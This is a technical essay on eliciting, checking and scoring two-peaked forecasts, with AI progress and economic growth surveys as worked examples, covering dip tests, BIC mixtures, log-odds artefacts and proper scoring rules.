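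Older surveys handled "never" with a tick-box. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that asked for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". Someone who thought the chance would never rise above 80% could give a year for 50% but would have to tick "never" for 90%, so the organiser would learn only that their ceiling was between 50% and 90%. LEAP asks for the ceiling directly in its two-part question.

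The "never" box does at least spare people from typing an enormous number of years, as some respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI seem to have done. But the years people chose still had a long tail. Across all groups, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081. For a 90% chance, the median was 2075 and the mean was 2183. The means were later because an answer could be centuries after the median but only decades before it. A "never" has no numerical value, so it can't be included in a mean, but it can be included in a median as an answer later than any year.

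Respondents to the same survey had to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. This assumption is also a condition, and it is easy to overlook. If a forecaster sees a 10% chance of such a disruption, and thinks it would rule out machine intelligence, the year they give for a 50% chance is the year for a 45% chance overall. An organiser who wants an overall forecast must also ask how likely the assumption is to hold.

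### Economic growth under three scenarios

Karger and colleagues applied scenarios to AI and economic growth in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts and, after removing respondents who did not meet the criteria, kept 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals. Another 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the analysis gives more weight to experienced economists and to North American ones.

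The fork had three branches, defined by what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews at the level of a good PhD student and handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
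- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days.

Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was to be the one a future panel of experts most often picked as the best match. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. The industry and policy professionals, grouped in the survey as AI experts, gave the rapid scenario 16.1%, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. Respondents then forecast annual growth in US GDP over two five-year periods. The table shows the median forecasts in per cent.

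| Group and period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–2029 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Economists, 2045–2049 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| AI experts, 2025–2029 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Superforecasters, 2025–2029 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2045–2049 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The economists' answers fit together well as a group. Weighting their three medians for 2025–2029 by their average probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall median. (The shortcut that fails for the invented forecaster does little harm here, because the branches are so close together.)

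The organisers also checked each person's answers and emailed the experts and superforecasters about anything suspicious. Respondents could then revise their forecasts. The organisers dropped a forecast only if its overall median fell outside the range of the three scenario medians and the respondent did not correct it. They also flagged answers that were merely unusual, such as growth above 30% or a direction of AI's effect that more than 85% of participants disagreed with. The revisions and exclusions changed little. The economists' median for 2025–2029 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their overall median stayed at 2.5%.

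Anyone looking for two peaks should keep checks for contradictions separate from checks for unusual answers. A contradiction is a mistake whatever the forecaster believes, but an unusual answer may come from a small camp, and a message questioning it may nudge the forecaster towards the majority. In this survey, the changes tended to make the groups' growth forecasts slightly more conservative but their forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force slightly more extreme.

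### Where the variance came from

To see how much the scenarios mattered, Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's quantiles, using a normal distribution for growth. Respondents had given 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, but only medians for the other two. The analysis therefore merged slow and moderate progress into one branch and worked out its mean and variance by subtraction. If v is a person's overall variance, p the probability of rapid progress, v_R and v_S the variances on the two branches, and d the gap between the branch means, then

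v = p × v_R + (1 − p) × v_S + p(1 − p) × d².

Everything except v_S follows from the fitted curves and the stated probability. Sometimes the equation gives a negative v_S, which is impossible. According to the paper's text, this happened for 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question and the period, but an appendix table gives 6% to 16%. For the public, the table gives 22% to 42%. The analysis excluded these distributions.

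The remaining curves went into a mixture. Each draw picks a scenario, then a forecaster, then an outcome from that forecaster's curve, so the total variance can be split four ways. The shares for the economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029 were as follows.

| | Within forecasters | Between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The scenarios therefore account for about 5% of the variance, and for nearly the same share in 2045–2049. In the invented forecast, the difference between the two worlds accounts for 90%. The method can detect a split of that size. In an example from the paper's appendix, two hypothetical forecasters expect growth of 6% or 8% under rapid progress and 2% or 2.4% otherwise, and the scenarios account for 89% of the variance.

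The paper uses the right-hand column to argue that economists disagree mainly about what happens to growth within a given scenario. The top right cell, which measures that disagreement, is more than fifty times larger than the bottom right cell, which measures disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities. The paper cites a contrary argument by Cunningham that disagreement about AI's economic effects is mostly disagreement about how fast AI will improve. If that were so, the bottom right cell should be large.

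The 0.3% is small even though economists disagree about AI. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, but that disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts, because rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to the growth they expect.

The largest share, 78.7%, is each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario. The two cells on the left add up to about 84% of the variance, all of it within forecasters, whereas Murphy and colleagues found a roughly even split across LEAP's questions. The within-forecaster share depends heavily on the question. For the labour force participation rate in 2050 (the proportion of adults who have or are looking for work), disagreement among the AI experts accounts for 62% of the variance.

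### Whether a second peak could have been hidden

The results are strong evidence against a large second peak in the economists' growth forecasts. The 5% share implies that the means of the rapid branch and the merged branch are about one percentage point apart, while the branches' standard deviations are about 2.0 and 1.4 points. Two bell curves this close together for their widths combine into a curve with a single peak.

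The low probability of rapid progress does not explain the small share. If economists had still given rapid progress a 14% probability but expected growth to be 12.5 points higher in that scenario, as in the invented forecast, that gap alone would have contributed a variance of about 19, compared with a total variance of 2.2 in the survey.

The respondents' answers before any curve fitting support the same conclusion. At least three-quarters of the economists gave an overall 90% quantile of 6.9% or less for 2045–2049, so they gave growth above 7% no more than a 10% chance.

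The survey could not, however, have shown a smaller second peak within one person's forecast. Three quantiles could not reveal the gap between the peaks, and a normal curve has only one peak whatever the answers are. A normal curve fitted by least squares to the invented forecaster's overall quantiles (1.5, 3.5 and 17.0) is centred on 7.3%, in the middle of the gap. It puts 26% of the probability between 5% and 9% growth, where the forecaster puts 1.3%.

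The subtraction formula, applied to this fitted curve and the forecaster's fast branch, gives the slow branch a variance of about −10. The analysis would have discarded this forecaster as incoherent, even though the answers are consistent with each other. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a badly fitting curve can produce such cases. The published results don't show how many of the discarded economists had two peaks in mind. Asking for three quantiles on every branch would have avoided the subtraction but added questions to an already long survey.

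The analysis also capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. In the invented forecast, the cap would move 38% of the probability down to exactly 10% and reduce the variance from 41.7 to about 14. The cap alone cannot explain the economists' result, because a rapid branch concentrated at 10% would still have produced far more variance than the survey found. The cap matters more for the AI experts, because at least a quarter of them gave a median of 10% or more for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress, so it removes differences in the range where a second cluster would be.

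The question had no separate branch for the end of human economic activity. The instructions told respondents to enter −100% if they thought this might happen, but the lowest quantile was 10%, so a respondent who gave it an 8% chance could not record that. A separate yes-or-no question would have captured it.

The timing of the fork also makes the forecasts more similar across branches. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the later growth question covers 2045–2049. A respondent who expects slow progress until 2030 and an explosion in 2035 has to include the explosion in the forecast for the slow branch. A fork based on AI in 2040 would separate the two worlds better for a forecast about the 2040s.

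The survey does contain a hint of two camps, on a different question. The 10 superforecasters who expected growth of at least 5% in 2025–2029 under rapid progress gave a median labour force participation rate of 30% for 2050 in the same scenario. The median among the 22 others was 59%. The middle half of answers ranged from 25% to 36% in the first group and from 54% to 61% in the second. The combined median, 54.6%, does not show this gap. Ten people are too few to establish a camp, but the gap is wide, and grouping people by their growth forecasts did not by itself guarantee a gap in their participation forecasts.

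### What respondents took the scenarios to mean

Karger and colleagues warn that their scenarios bundle several abilities together. When two people imagine rapid progress, one may picture brilliant software and clumsy robots while the other pictures both software and robots far ahead of people. The two may also disagree about how far AI would exceed the threshold for "rapid". In either case, the analysis would count a disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics, which would weaken the case against Cunningham. Karger and colleagues argue that the effect is probably small, because respondents whose written reasons departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

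The paper also suggests that the historical data shown on the screen may have kept growth forecasts close to past rates, and that the sample may have missed people with the most extreme views. LEAP repeated a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist in that survey gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample, but forecast similar growth in that scenario for 2025–2029 (3.0%, compared with 3.3% in the original). This fits the finding that these economists' views on AI progress have little effect on their growth forecasts.

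LEAP had already used the scenarios in 2025. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, so respondents who expected much less had no suitable option. The question asked for the best match, so slow progress was the right choice for them. But that option then covers everything from stagnation to a very capable assistant. A fourth option for progress below all three descriptions would have separated these outcomes.

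The post's other, more serious objection is that LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose one person is certain that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 20% chance that everyone will choose it and an 80% chance that nobody will. Both answer 20%, but only the second has a two-peaked forecast. Karger and colleagues' survey corrected this by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice. It also showed respondents the averages from LEAP's earlier question, including 22.3% for rapid progress, which may have influenced their answers.

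### Conditions that test why people disagree

A condition can also be evidence that might arrive before the outcome is known. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, tried this in a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

The study measured progress in effective compute, which combines spending on computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a later model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as having tripled if, in some two-year period, effective compute grew by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

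The experts gave a median probability of acceleration of 20%, and the superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups then made forecasts on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, and the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Strong results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed both groups' forecasts little, because many participants already expected such results by 2027. METR concludes that month-long research ability would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

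The law of total probability gives a way to check such answers. If A is the acceleration and E the evidence, then

P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E).

If one person held the superforecasters' median forecasts, 8% would have to be at least P(E) × 18%, so P(E), the probability of the evidence, could be at most 44%. A P(E) of 60%, for example, would contradict the other two forecasts. An organiser should therefore ask for P(E) too, and send any conflicting forecasts back to the forecaster.

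The experts' median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. For one person, that would mean either that the evidence was almost certain to arrive or that it made little difference. For a group of eight, it could also mean that some people raised their estimates while others lowered theirs. With so few participants, one or two people can shift a median, so the convergence between the groups is only suggestive.

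The two groups still disagreed about the consequences of acceleration when they were told to assume it. The study asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when the assumed acceleration was threefold or even tenfold, but the gap remained. In this study, as in the growth survey, much of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the world.

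The participants' reasons suggest that they did not all interpret the condition the same way. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were divided on whether it did. Some of the remaining gap may therefore still come from disagreement about AI's abilities. To help settle this, the organiser could add a further fork, asking for the probability that AGI exists given the acceleration, and then for the probability of each event with and without AGI.

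## Checking whether the two peaks are real

If a histogram of a panel's answers shows two humps, the organiser should rule out chance, the way the chart was drawn and the wording of the questionnaire before describing them as two camps. The checks below use one number from each person, such as a central growth forecast or the probability of an event by a given year. They don't work on values sampled from a pooled curve, because with enough samples even the slightest dip becomes statistically significant. If both peaks are in one person's forecast, the organiser can show that person the curve and ask whether they intended both.

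### From the raw answers to a test

The first step is to plot every answer as a dot, with identical answers stacked, before fitting any curve, because smoothing can make a stack of answers at one round number look like a broad peak. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, examined the standard classroom example of two peaks, the heights of men and women together. In national data on Americans in their twenties, the men average 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations just under 3 inches, and bell curves with those values combine into a single peak. Photographs of students lined up by height do show two peaks, but in one line-up of 143 students that impression came largely from spikes at popular heights such as six feet.

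The second step is to redraw the histogram with several bin widths. Suppose a panel's growth forecasts were spread like the invented forecast. Bins 5 points wide would hold 60, 2, 18, 18 and 2% of the answers. Merging them into bins 10 points wide would give 62, 36 and 2%, which hides the second peak. Narrow bins can create false peaks. If people round probabilities to the nearest 10%, for example, bins 5 points wide will be alternately full and empty. A real peak should still appear at several reasonable widths and when the bin edges are shifted.

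The third step is a formal test. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) compares the sample's CDF with the closest single-peaked CDF. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two. The invented growth forecast has a dip of about 0.06, so even the closest single-peaked CDF is off by about 6 percentage points somewhere. The p-value is the share of samples of the same size, drawn from a flat distribution, whose dip is at least as large. The test uses a flat distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked shape that is hardest to tell apart from two peaks. A small p-value is therefore good evidence against a single peak, if the answers are independent and not heavily rounded.

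The fourth step is to fit one normal curve to the answers, then a mixture of two, and compare them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L),

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of answers and L the likelihood of the answers under the fitted curve. The lower BIC wins. One normal curve has two parameters and a mixture of two has five, so with 100 answers the second component must raise ln(L) by at least 6.9 to justify itself. Rexhepi and Brestovci (2026) used this comparison on the heights and weights of 2,622 Albanian school-leavers, first for everyone together and then for each sex. A forecasting organiser can do the same with the whole panel and then with each profession or questionnaire version. If the whole panel needs two components but each group needs only one, the groups are probably the source of the split.

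Two normal curves can fit the forecasts better than one even when the forecasts have only one peak. The two curves may be fitting a single skewed hump, or there may be two real groups whose combined curve has one peak, as with the heights of men and women. The organiser therefore still has to check how far apart the fitted curves are. Schilling and colleagues give a short proof that an equal mixture of two normal curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means differ by more than two standard deviations. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. By symmetry, the mixture is level at the midpoint between the means. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, so the mixture has a dip there between two peaks. If they are closer, both bend downwards and the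 midpoint is the top of a single peak.

Unequal weights usually increase the separation needed for two peaks. With equal standard deviations, a 60/40 mixture needs a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations, and a 70/30 mixture about 2.7. When the standard deviations differ somewhat, the rough minimum is their sum rather than "two standard deviations". The two worlds in the invented forecast easily exceed this minimum, since their means are 12.5 points apart and their standard deviations add up to 4.

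The last step is to check whether the sample is large enough, because a panel of 100 may contain two peaks even if the dip test finds no significant result. Maechler's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, which documents the test's implementation in R, gives an example with 50 values from each of two bell curves whose means are three standard deviations apart. The valley is 36% lower than the peaks, yet the test usually finds no significant result. This is because the best single-peaked CDF lies within 2 percentage points of the true one, while in a sample of 100 the share of answers below a central value has a standard error of 5 points. With 1,000 answers, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

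Small samples can also produce peaks by chance. A 1914 photograph shows 175 students arranged by height in two clear peaks. All of them were men and were measured without shoes, so neither a mix of sexes nor students rounding up their own heights can explain the shape.

### The number of peaks depends on the scale

Probabilities have a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1, and this alone can produce two peaks. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale with no limits on which 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 99% is about 4.6. Suppose the experts' log-odds form a single bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Frederic and Lad, in *Two Moments of the Logitnormal Distribution*, give the condition for a peak or a valley in the corresponding distribution of probabilities:

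ln(x / (1 − x)) = σ²(2x − 1) + μ.

When the bell curve is centred on even odds, μ is 0 and x = ½ is always a solution. At ½, the left side has a slope of 4 and the right side has a slope of 2σ². If σ² is above 2, the right side is steeper and the two sides meet twice more, once toward each end of the scale. Those two solutions are peaks, and ½ becomes the valley between them. The table shows the percentage of experts in each fifth of the probability scale for three variances.

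| Variance of log-odds | Middle two-thirds of experts | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% to 73% | 8 | 26 | 31 | 26 | 8 |
| 2 | 20% to 80% | 16 | 22 | 23 | 22 | 16 |
| 9 | 5% to 95% | 32 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 32 |

The log-odds of the experts in the last row form one bell curve, with more people at even odds than at any other point, even though their probabilities look polarised. Experts who cluster at 0 and 1 may therefore reflect one wide spread of opinion. For the same reason, Frederic and Lad warn statisticians that someone who picks a large σ² to express ignorance about a proportion is expressing a fairly strong belief that it is close to 0 or 1.

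The percentage scale can also hide a split. If half a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe near 1 in 10,000 and the other half near 1 in 100, all their forecasts fall in the lowest bar of an ordinary histogram. The two groups are 4.6 apart in log-odds, which is enough for two clear peaks if each group has a standard deviation of about 1.

An organiser should plot the answers on both scales, because neither is the correct one. A range that nobody chose stays empty on either scale, so a wide empty gap is better evidence of two camps than a shallow dip between peaks.

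### False peaks from the questionnaire and the sample

A heap at 50% is the best-documented artefact. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, trace it to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to say that they don't know. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, describe excessive use of 50% as a typical finding of surveys that let people type any number. The heap does most harm when the other answers are low. On a question about extinction where most people answer below 10%, a dozen people who mean "no idea" will look like a small group of very alarmed people. To check for this, the organiser can compare the number of answers at exactly 50% with the numbers at 40% and 60%, and ask everyone who enters 50% whether they mean an even chance or can't say. Deleting all the 50s would be a mistake, because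 some people do believe in an even chance.

Rounding to 0 and 100 can create peaks at the ends of the scale. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.5% may type 0, as may someone in a hurry who thinks it is 3%. The organiser should count the exact 0s and 100s and redraw the histogram with them in a separate colour. If the end peaks consist almost entirely of those two values, a follow-up question offering "below 0.1%", "0.1–1%" and "1–5%" will show how much of the peak reflects firm belief rather than rounding. The log-odds plot can't help here because the log-odds of 0 and 100% are infinite.

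Forecasts can form two peaks because respondents interpret the question differently, even when they agree about what will happen. For example, some may take "AI can do every job" to mean that the technology exists, and others that employers have adopted it. Asking respondents to state their interpretation in a sentence, and plotting the forecasts for each interpretation separately, will reveal this.

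Merging answers to differently framed questions leaves a similar trace. If the organiser assigned the versions at random, any systematic difference between the groups comes from the questionnaire. But a difference in averages is not always enough to create a second peak. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the published report of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, puts the 50% date for machines that can do all tasks 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. That doubling is a difference of 0.7 on a natural-log scale. Individual dates in the fixed-probabilities group have a standard deviation of about 0.95 on the same scale, so the two groups are less than one standard deviation apart. If each group's dates followed a bell curve of about that width, merging them would produce a single peak.

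The fifth false peak comes from recruiting in two communities. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 2005 survey that asked public health experts and technology experts for the probability that an avian flu virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. In a sample like this, the relative height of any two peaks depends on how many people the organiser invited from each community. The remedy is to plot the communities separately and report their sizes.

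Claims of clustering may also rest on correlations between beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* concludes from such correlations that 111 AI experts cluster into two viewpoints, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. For instance, people who think catastrophic risks are overstated also tend to think that people can always switch a misbehaving AI off. These correlations would appear even if everyone stood somewhere on one continuous line from sceptical to worried. The standard deviations of the nine belief questions, on a five-point scale, run from 1.03 to 1.32. An even spread over the five options would give 1.41 and an even split between the two extremes would give 2, so the answers aren't concentrated at the two ends of the scale. The sample also combined authors from a machine learning conference with safety researchers, most of them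 from a single fellowship. The safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for the conference authors.

### The answers on full automation of labour

The Expert Survey has the clearest two-peaked histogram in AI forecasting. Adamczewski plotted the probability that each respondent gave to full automation of labour by each of several years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of answers are close to 0, with a tail of higher ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two big clusters, one near 0 and the other near 1, which Adamczewski calls extremely polarised. For 2500, most respondents are nearly certain that full automation will have happened, but a minority still give it a low probability. Answers to the question about all tasks also shift from low to high in later years, but never split so strongly.

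The survey asked nobody about 2080 or 2100, so the histograms show values read off the fitted curves. In the fixed-years group, the latest date people were asked about was 50 years ahead, or 2073, and everything later is extrapolation. This is a bigger concern than sample size, which is adequate, since 774 people answered the question about full automation and 1,714 answered the one about all tasks.

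The two framings also contribute unequally, and the fixed-years group adds mostly to the low cluster. At least half of its respondents gave full automation a chance of 10% or less within 50 years, and only about 15% gave it more than 60%. At least 15% of the group typed 0% even for 50 years ahead, so some of the low cluster consists of exact zeros.

The fixed-probabilities group nevertheless has both clusters by itself. At least 15% of this group expected a 90% chance within 35 years, so they were at 90% or above well before 2080. At least another 15% did not expect even a 10% chance for 100 years, so they were at 10% or below in 2100. At most 70% of the group is left between 10% and 90%, an average of less than 9% per tenth of the scale, compared with 15% or more in each outer tenth. No single-peaked distribution has more at both ends than in the middle, so the two peaks on the probability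 scale are real and do not result from merging the framings or fitting curves.

The two peaks may still not represent two camps. The dates behind the probabilities look much more like a single spread. In the fixed-probabilities group, the number of years until a 50% chance was 20 at the 15th percentile, 70 at the median and 200 at the 85th percentile. The median is 3.5 times the 15th percentile and the 85th percentile is 2.9 times the median, which is about what a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years would give.

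A simple model shows how one spread of dates can turn into two clusters of probabilities. Suppose each expert's uncertainty about the date is a bell curve in log years with standard deviation w, and the experts' median dates form another bell curve with standard deviation b. An expert with log median date m gives the event by year t a probability of

p = Φ((ln t − m) / w),

where t counts years from the survey and Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. If b is smaller than w, the experts' probabilities for any year have one peak. If b is larger, they pile up at 0 and 1. In other words, two clusters appear whenever between-forecaster disagreement about the date exceeds within-forecaster uncertainty. Any given year then falls well after the dates some experts have in mind and well before the dates of others, and few people are left in the middle.

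The survey's percentiles give rough values for both quantities. For full automation, the median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance were 40 and 100 years, which makes w about 0.36, while b is about 1.1. With these values, the model puts 41% of the experts below a 10% probability for 2080 and 28% above 90%. For 2100 the shares are 31% and 37%. For all tasks, the median answers were 5 and 50 years, which makes w about 0.90, while b is about 0.95. Because w and b are nearly equal here, the model gives an almost flat histogram, with about 11% of the experts in each outer tenth for a year near the panel's median date. On this account, the experts polarise over full automation mainly because each gives a narrow range of dates, as they disagree about the dates only slightly more than they do for all tasks.

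The estimates are crude, because the median answers for 10% and 90% may come from different people and respondents' ranges differ in width. Somewhat more of the fixed-years group's all-tasks answers are also near 0% or 100% than the model predicts. For 40 years ahead, at least 15% of that group gave 10% or less and at least 15% gave 95% or more. Three percentiles are also too few to rule out a gap in the dates, so the respondents who entered enormous numbers of years could be a small separate group.

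Anyone can test whether there are two camps using the anonymised answers published with AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The test would be to plot, on a logarithmic scale, the year each respondent in the fixed-probabilities group gave for a 50% chance of full automation, and to run the dip test on the logged years. If there are two camps, the plot should show a range of dates that few people chose, and the cluster near 1 should stop growing for the years in that range. Plotting respondents by region would also be worthwhile, because Grace and colleagues found that those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to master all tasks significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

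## Scoring two-peaked forecasts once the outcome is known

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster believes the distribution Q but may report any distribution P. If S(P, Q) is the average penalty for reporting P when outcomes follow Q, the rule is proper when

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every P and Q. It is strictly proper when only the honest report reaches the minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play.

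The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who believes the probability is q expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's report cannot change the second term, and the first term is zero only when p equals q. The invented forecaster gives the fast world a 40% chance, and reporting 40% gives an expected score of 0.24. Reporting 0% would worsen the expected score to 0.40.

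Improper scoring rules can reward forecasters for deleting a peak. Under the simplest one, the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In a fair-die example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who honestly gives a six a 17% chance scores 0.72 on average, but would score 0.80 by saying 5%. Under the same rule, the invented forecaster would do best to put 100% on the slow world. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that the version of this rule for densities favours a very narrow spike where the true density is highest, which here is at 2.5% growth.

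A more tempting mistake is to give credit for probability placed near the outcome as well as on it. FluSight, a US influenza forecasting competition, did this for several seasons with a logarithmic score that also counted the probability in bins close to the outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the score was meant to measure accuracy of practical significance, but that it is improper. Suppose such a rule counts one level on either side, and an expert believes the outcome is equally likely to be level 6 or level 8 on a ten-level scale. The expert would get a perfect score in either case by reporting 100% on level 7, which they consider impossible.

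### The formulas and what they reward

The table gives the main proper scores for quantities and ordered categories, all written so that lower is better. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

| Score | Formula for outcome y | What the forecaster supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −ln f(y) | A density f, or a probability for each category |
| CRPS | ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx | A CDF F |
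| Quantile (pinball), level τ | 2 × (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (q − y) | The τ quantile q |
| Interval, level 1 − α | (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) × 1{y < l} + (2/α)(y − u) × 1{y > u} | The α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles, l and u |
| Ranked probability | Σ (Fᵢ − Oᵢ)², over all categories but the last | A probability for each ordered category |

In the last row, Fᵢ is the forecast probability of category i or lower, and Oᵢ is 1 if the outcome was in category i or lower and 0 if it was higher.

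The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the outcome, so a forecaster with two peaks scores well if the outcome falls near either peak and badly if it falls in the valley between them. When the peaks hardly overlap, the score separates into two parts. If growth turns out to be 15%, the invented forecaster's score is 2.93. Of this, 0.92 is −ln 0.4, the penalty for giving the fast world only 40%, and the other 2.02 comes from the spread within that world. An organiser who asked about the fork and the branches separately can therefore see which answer worsened the score more.

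CRPS is the Brier score for the question "Will growth be at or below x?", added up over every x. In the invented CDF, each percentage point of growth that the plateau spans adds about 0.16 to the score if the slow world arrives and 0.36 if the fast one does. The penalty for splitting probability between two worlds therefore grows with the distance between them. An honest forecaster who believes only the left-hand curve expects a CRPS of 0.56, while one who believes the full mixture expects 3.47, so in a plain average across questions, one two-peaked question can weigh as much as six ordinary ones. Setting a weight for each question in advance avoids this.

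The quantile score is the natural choice for surveys that collect quantiles, but it doesn't show whether there is a valley between them. The single-peaked lognormal that matches the invented forecaster's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles gets the same scores at those levels as the two-peaked forecast, whatever the outcome, so no number of resolved questions could separate the two shapes. Collecting more quantiles helps, and the average quantile score over many evenly spaced levels approaches CRPS.

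The interval score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing it. The invented forecaster's 80% interval, from 1.5% to 17.0%, scores 15.5 for any outcome inside it, including one in the valley. Growth of 20% is 3 points above the interval and would score 15.5 + 10 × 3 = 45.5. A central interval has to span the valley. Two separate ranges, 0.6–4.4% and 12.6–17.4%, would cover the same 80% with a combined width of 8.7 points, but Bracher and colleagues restrict their method to central intervals because scoring other kinds is conceptually difficult. Their weighted interval score combines many central intervals with the error of the median, and with suitable weights it closely approximates CRPS.

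The ranked probability score extends CRPS to ordered categories, such as the levels of the Technological Richter Scale. Someone who puts 50% on level 6 and 50% on level 10 scores 1.0 if the outcome is either of those levels, and also 1.0 if it is level 8, to which they gave no probability. Their logarithmic score would be 0.69 at level 6 or 10 and infinite at level 8. The ranked probability score still rewards honesty, since reporting 100% on level 8 would worsen their expected score from 1.0 to 2.0.

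### What hiding the gap costs

Strict propriety guarantees that misreporting costs something, but the amount depends on the score. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, list the expected losses. Let the forecaster believe a distribution with density g and CDF G, and report one with density f and CDF F. The expected loss is then

- ∫ g(x) ln(g(x) / f(x)) dx under the logarithmic score, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence;
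- ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx under CRPS.

Under the log score, the expected penalty for misreporting depends on the ratio of the forecaster's density to the reported density, so it is large when the report gives far too little density to outcomes the forecaster thinks likely. Under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), it depends on the difference between the two sets of cumulative probabilities. Smoothing two peaks into one changes the density severalfold but the cumulative probabilities much less.

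If the invented forecast is one person's belief, the expected CRPS of reporting it honestly is half the average distance between two independent draws from it. With probability 0.36 both draws come from the slow world and are 1.13 points apart on average. With probability 0.16 both come from the fast world and are 3.39 apart, and with probability 0.48 they come from different worlds and are 12.5 apart. The average distance is therefore 6.95, and the expected CRPS is 3.47. The expected log loss is 0.67 for not knowing which world will arrive plus 0.6 × 1.42 + 0.4 × 2.52 for the spread within each, which totals 2.53 nats (the unit of natural logarithms).

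Now suppose the forecaster reports a single normal curve with the same mean, 7.5%, and the same variance, 41.7. The table compares the two reports.

| Growth | CRPS, two-peaked | CRPS, single curve | Log loss, two-peaked | Log loss, single curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.43 | 3.08 |
| 7.5% | 2.53 | 1.51 | 6.06 | 2.78 |
| 15% | 4.98 | 4.64 | 2.93 | 3.46 |
| Expected | 3.47 | 3.79 | 2.53 | 3.28 |

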